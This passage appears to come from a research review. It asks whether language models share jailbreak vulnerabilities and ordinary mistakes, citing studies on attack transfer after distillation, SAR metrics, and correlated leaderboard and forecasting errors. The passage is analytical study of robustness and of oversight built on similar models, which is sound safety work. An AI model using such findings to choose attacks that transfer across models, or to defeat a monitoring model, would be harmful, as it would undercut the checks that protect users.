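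Every count fell at each stage, but by different amounts in the two pools. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered the count for defeating all the models by 25% in the eight-model pool and by only 6% in the six-model pool. Training on Claude's answers then lowered it by another 6% in the eight-model pool and by 44% in the six-model pool. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same general trend with other attacks.

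Fewer inputs might be enough because the models came to share weaknesses, or because each model became easier to defeat. A third pool, of ten small models, gives some evidence on which explanation is right. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that SAR is a more sensitive sign of risk to the pool than individual robustness.

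But SAR can fall much faster than individual robustness even if the models share no new weaknesses. Defeating 85% of ten models means defeating nine. Suppose three inputs defeat eight of them, and the other two resist every input. No set of inputs can defeat nine, so SAR is 1. If training then makes one of those two vulnerable to a fourth input, which works on no other model, four inputs now defeat nine models. SAR drops to 0.4, while individual robustness falls only from 20% to 10%.

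The original models in the six-model pool had no safety training, so some may have avoided a harmful answer only because they couldn't produce a useful one. Training on a stronger model's answers could change that. A good control would give each model the same amount of training from a different teacher. If SAR fell less than it did with a shared teacher, the shared teacher would be the likely reason for the difference.

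Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that training one language model on another's answers to harmless questions made attacks transfer better between them.

### Do language models make the same ordinary mistakes?

We have much more evidence on whether language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

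In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes in a study of 130 models. The trend held when they subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce and compared only models from different developers.

Combining models helps much less when their mistakes are correlated. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is equivalent to that of 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. By this formula, ten copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families are equivalent to 2.2.

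A high correlation can also arise because the models are scored against the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so the models' errors on a question all include the same outcome. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

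Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two independent models each choose the most tempting of three wrong answers 75% of the time, and otherwise choose evenly between the other two, they agree 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that allows each answer choice its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But this method can hide shared blind spots, because it counts a question as hard when every model in the sample misses it for the same reason. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and correlations appeared as the researchers added models from other developers. On the larger leaderboard,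 some similarities remained between models with related origins.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also accounted for wrong answers that tempt many models. They tested 38 recent models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would match by chance. On average, pairs still shared more mistakes than this estimate predicted.

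Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' writing was on unrelated tasks, using the space a compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together. Pairs with the most similar writing shared more mistakes beyond chance than pairs with the least similar writing, scoring 0.167 and 0.086 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This is good evidence that models share some mistakes for reasons other than the questions themselves.

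The models in these studies shared mistakes on questions that nobody had altered to cause errors, so the results don't establish that they share adversarial weaknesses. Models that make the same ordinary mistakes might need quite different alterations to fool them, because their gradients can point in different directions. One altered input might also fool two models that answer every ordinary question correctly and so have no mistakes in common.

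For image classifiers, Hwang and colleagues found only a modest link between attack transfer and shared ordinary mistakes. They averaged the outputs of every pair of their 69 networks and measured how much this reduced ordinary errors. Pairs with more transfer between them gained less, as expected if shared weaknesses and shared mistakes go together, but the correlation was only −0.32, so differences in transfer account for only about a tenth of the variation in the gain. For someone choosing a backup model, attacking both models with the same inputs is therefore a better test of whether one attack would defeat both than comparing their ordinary mistakes.
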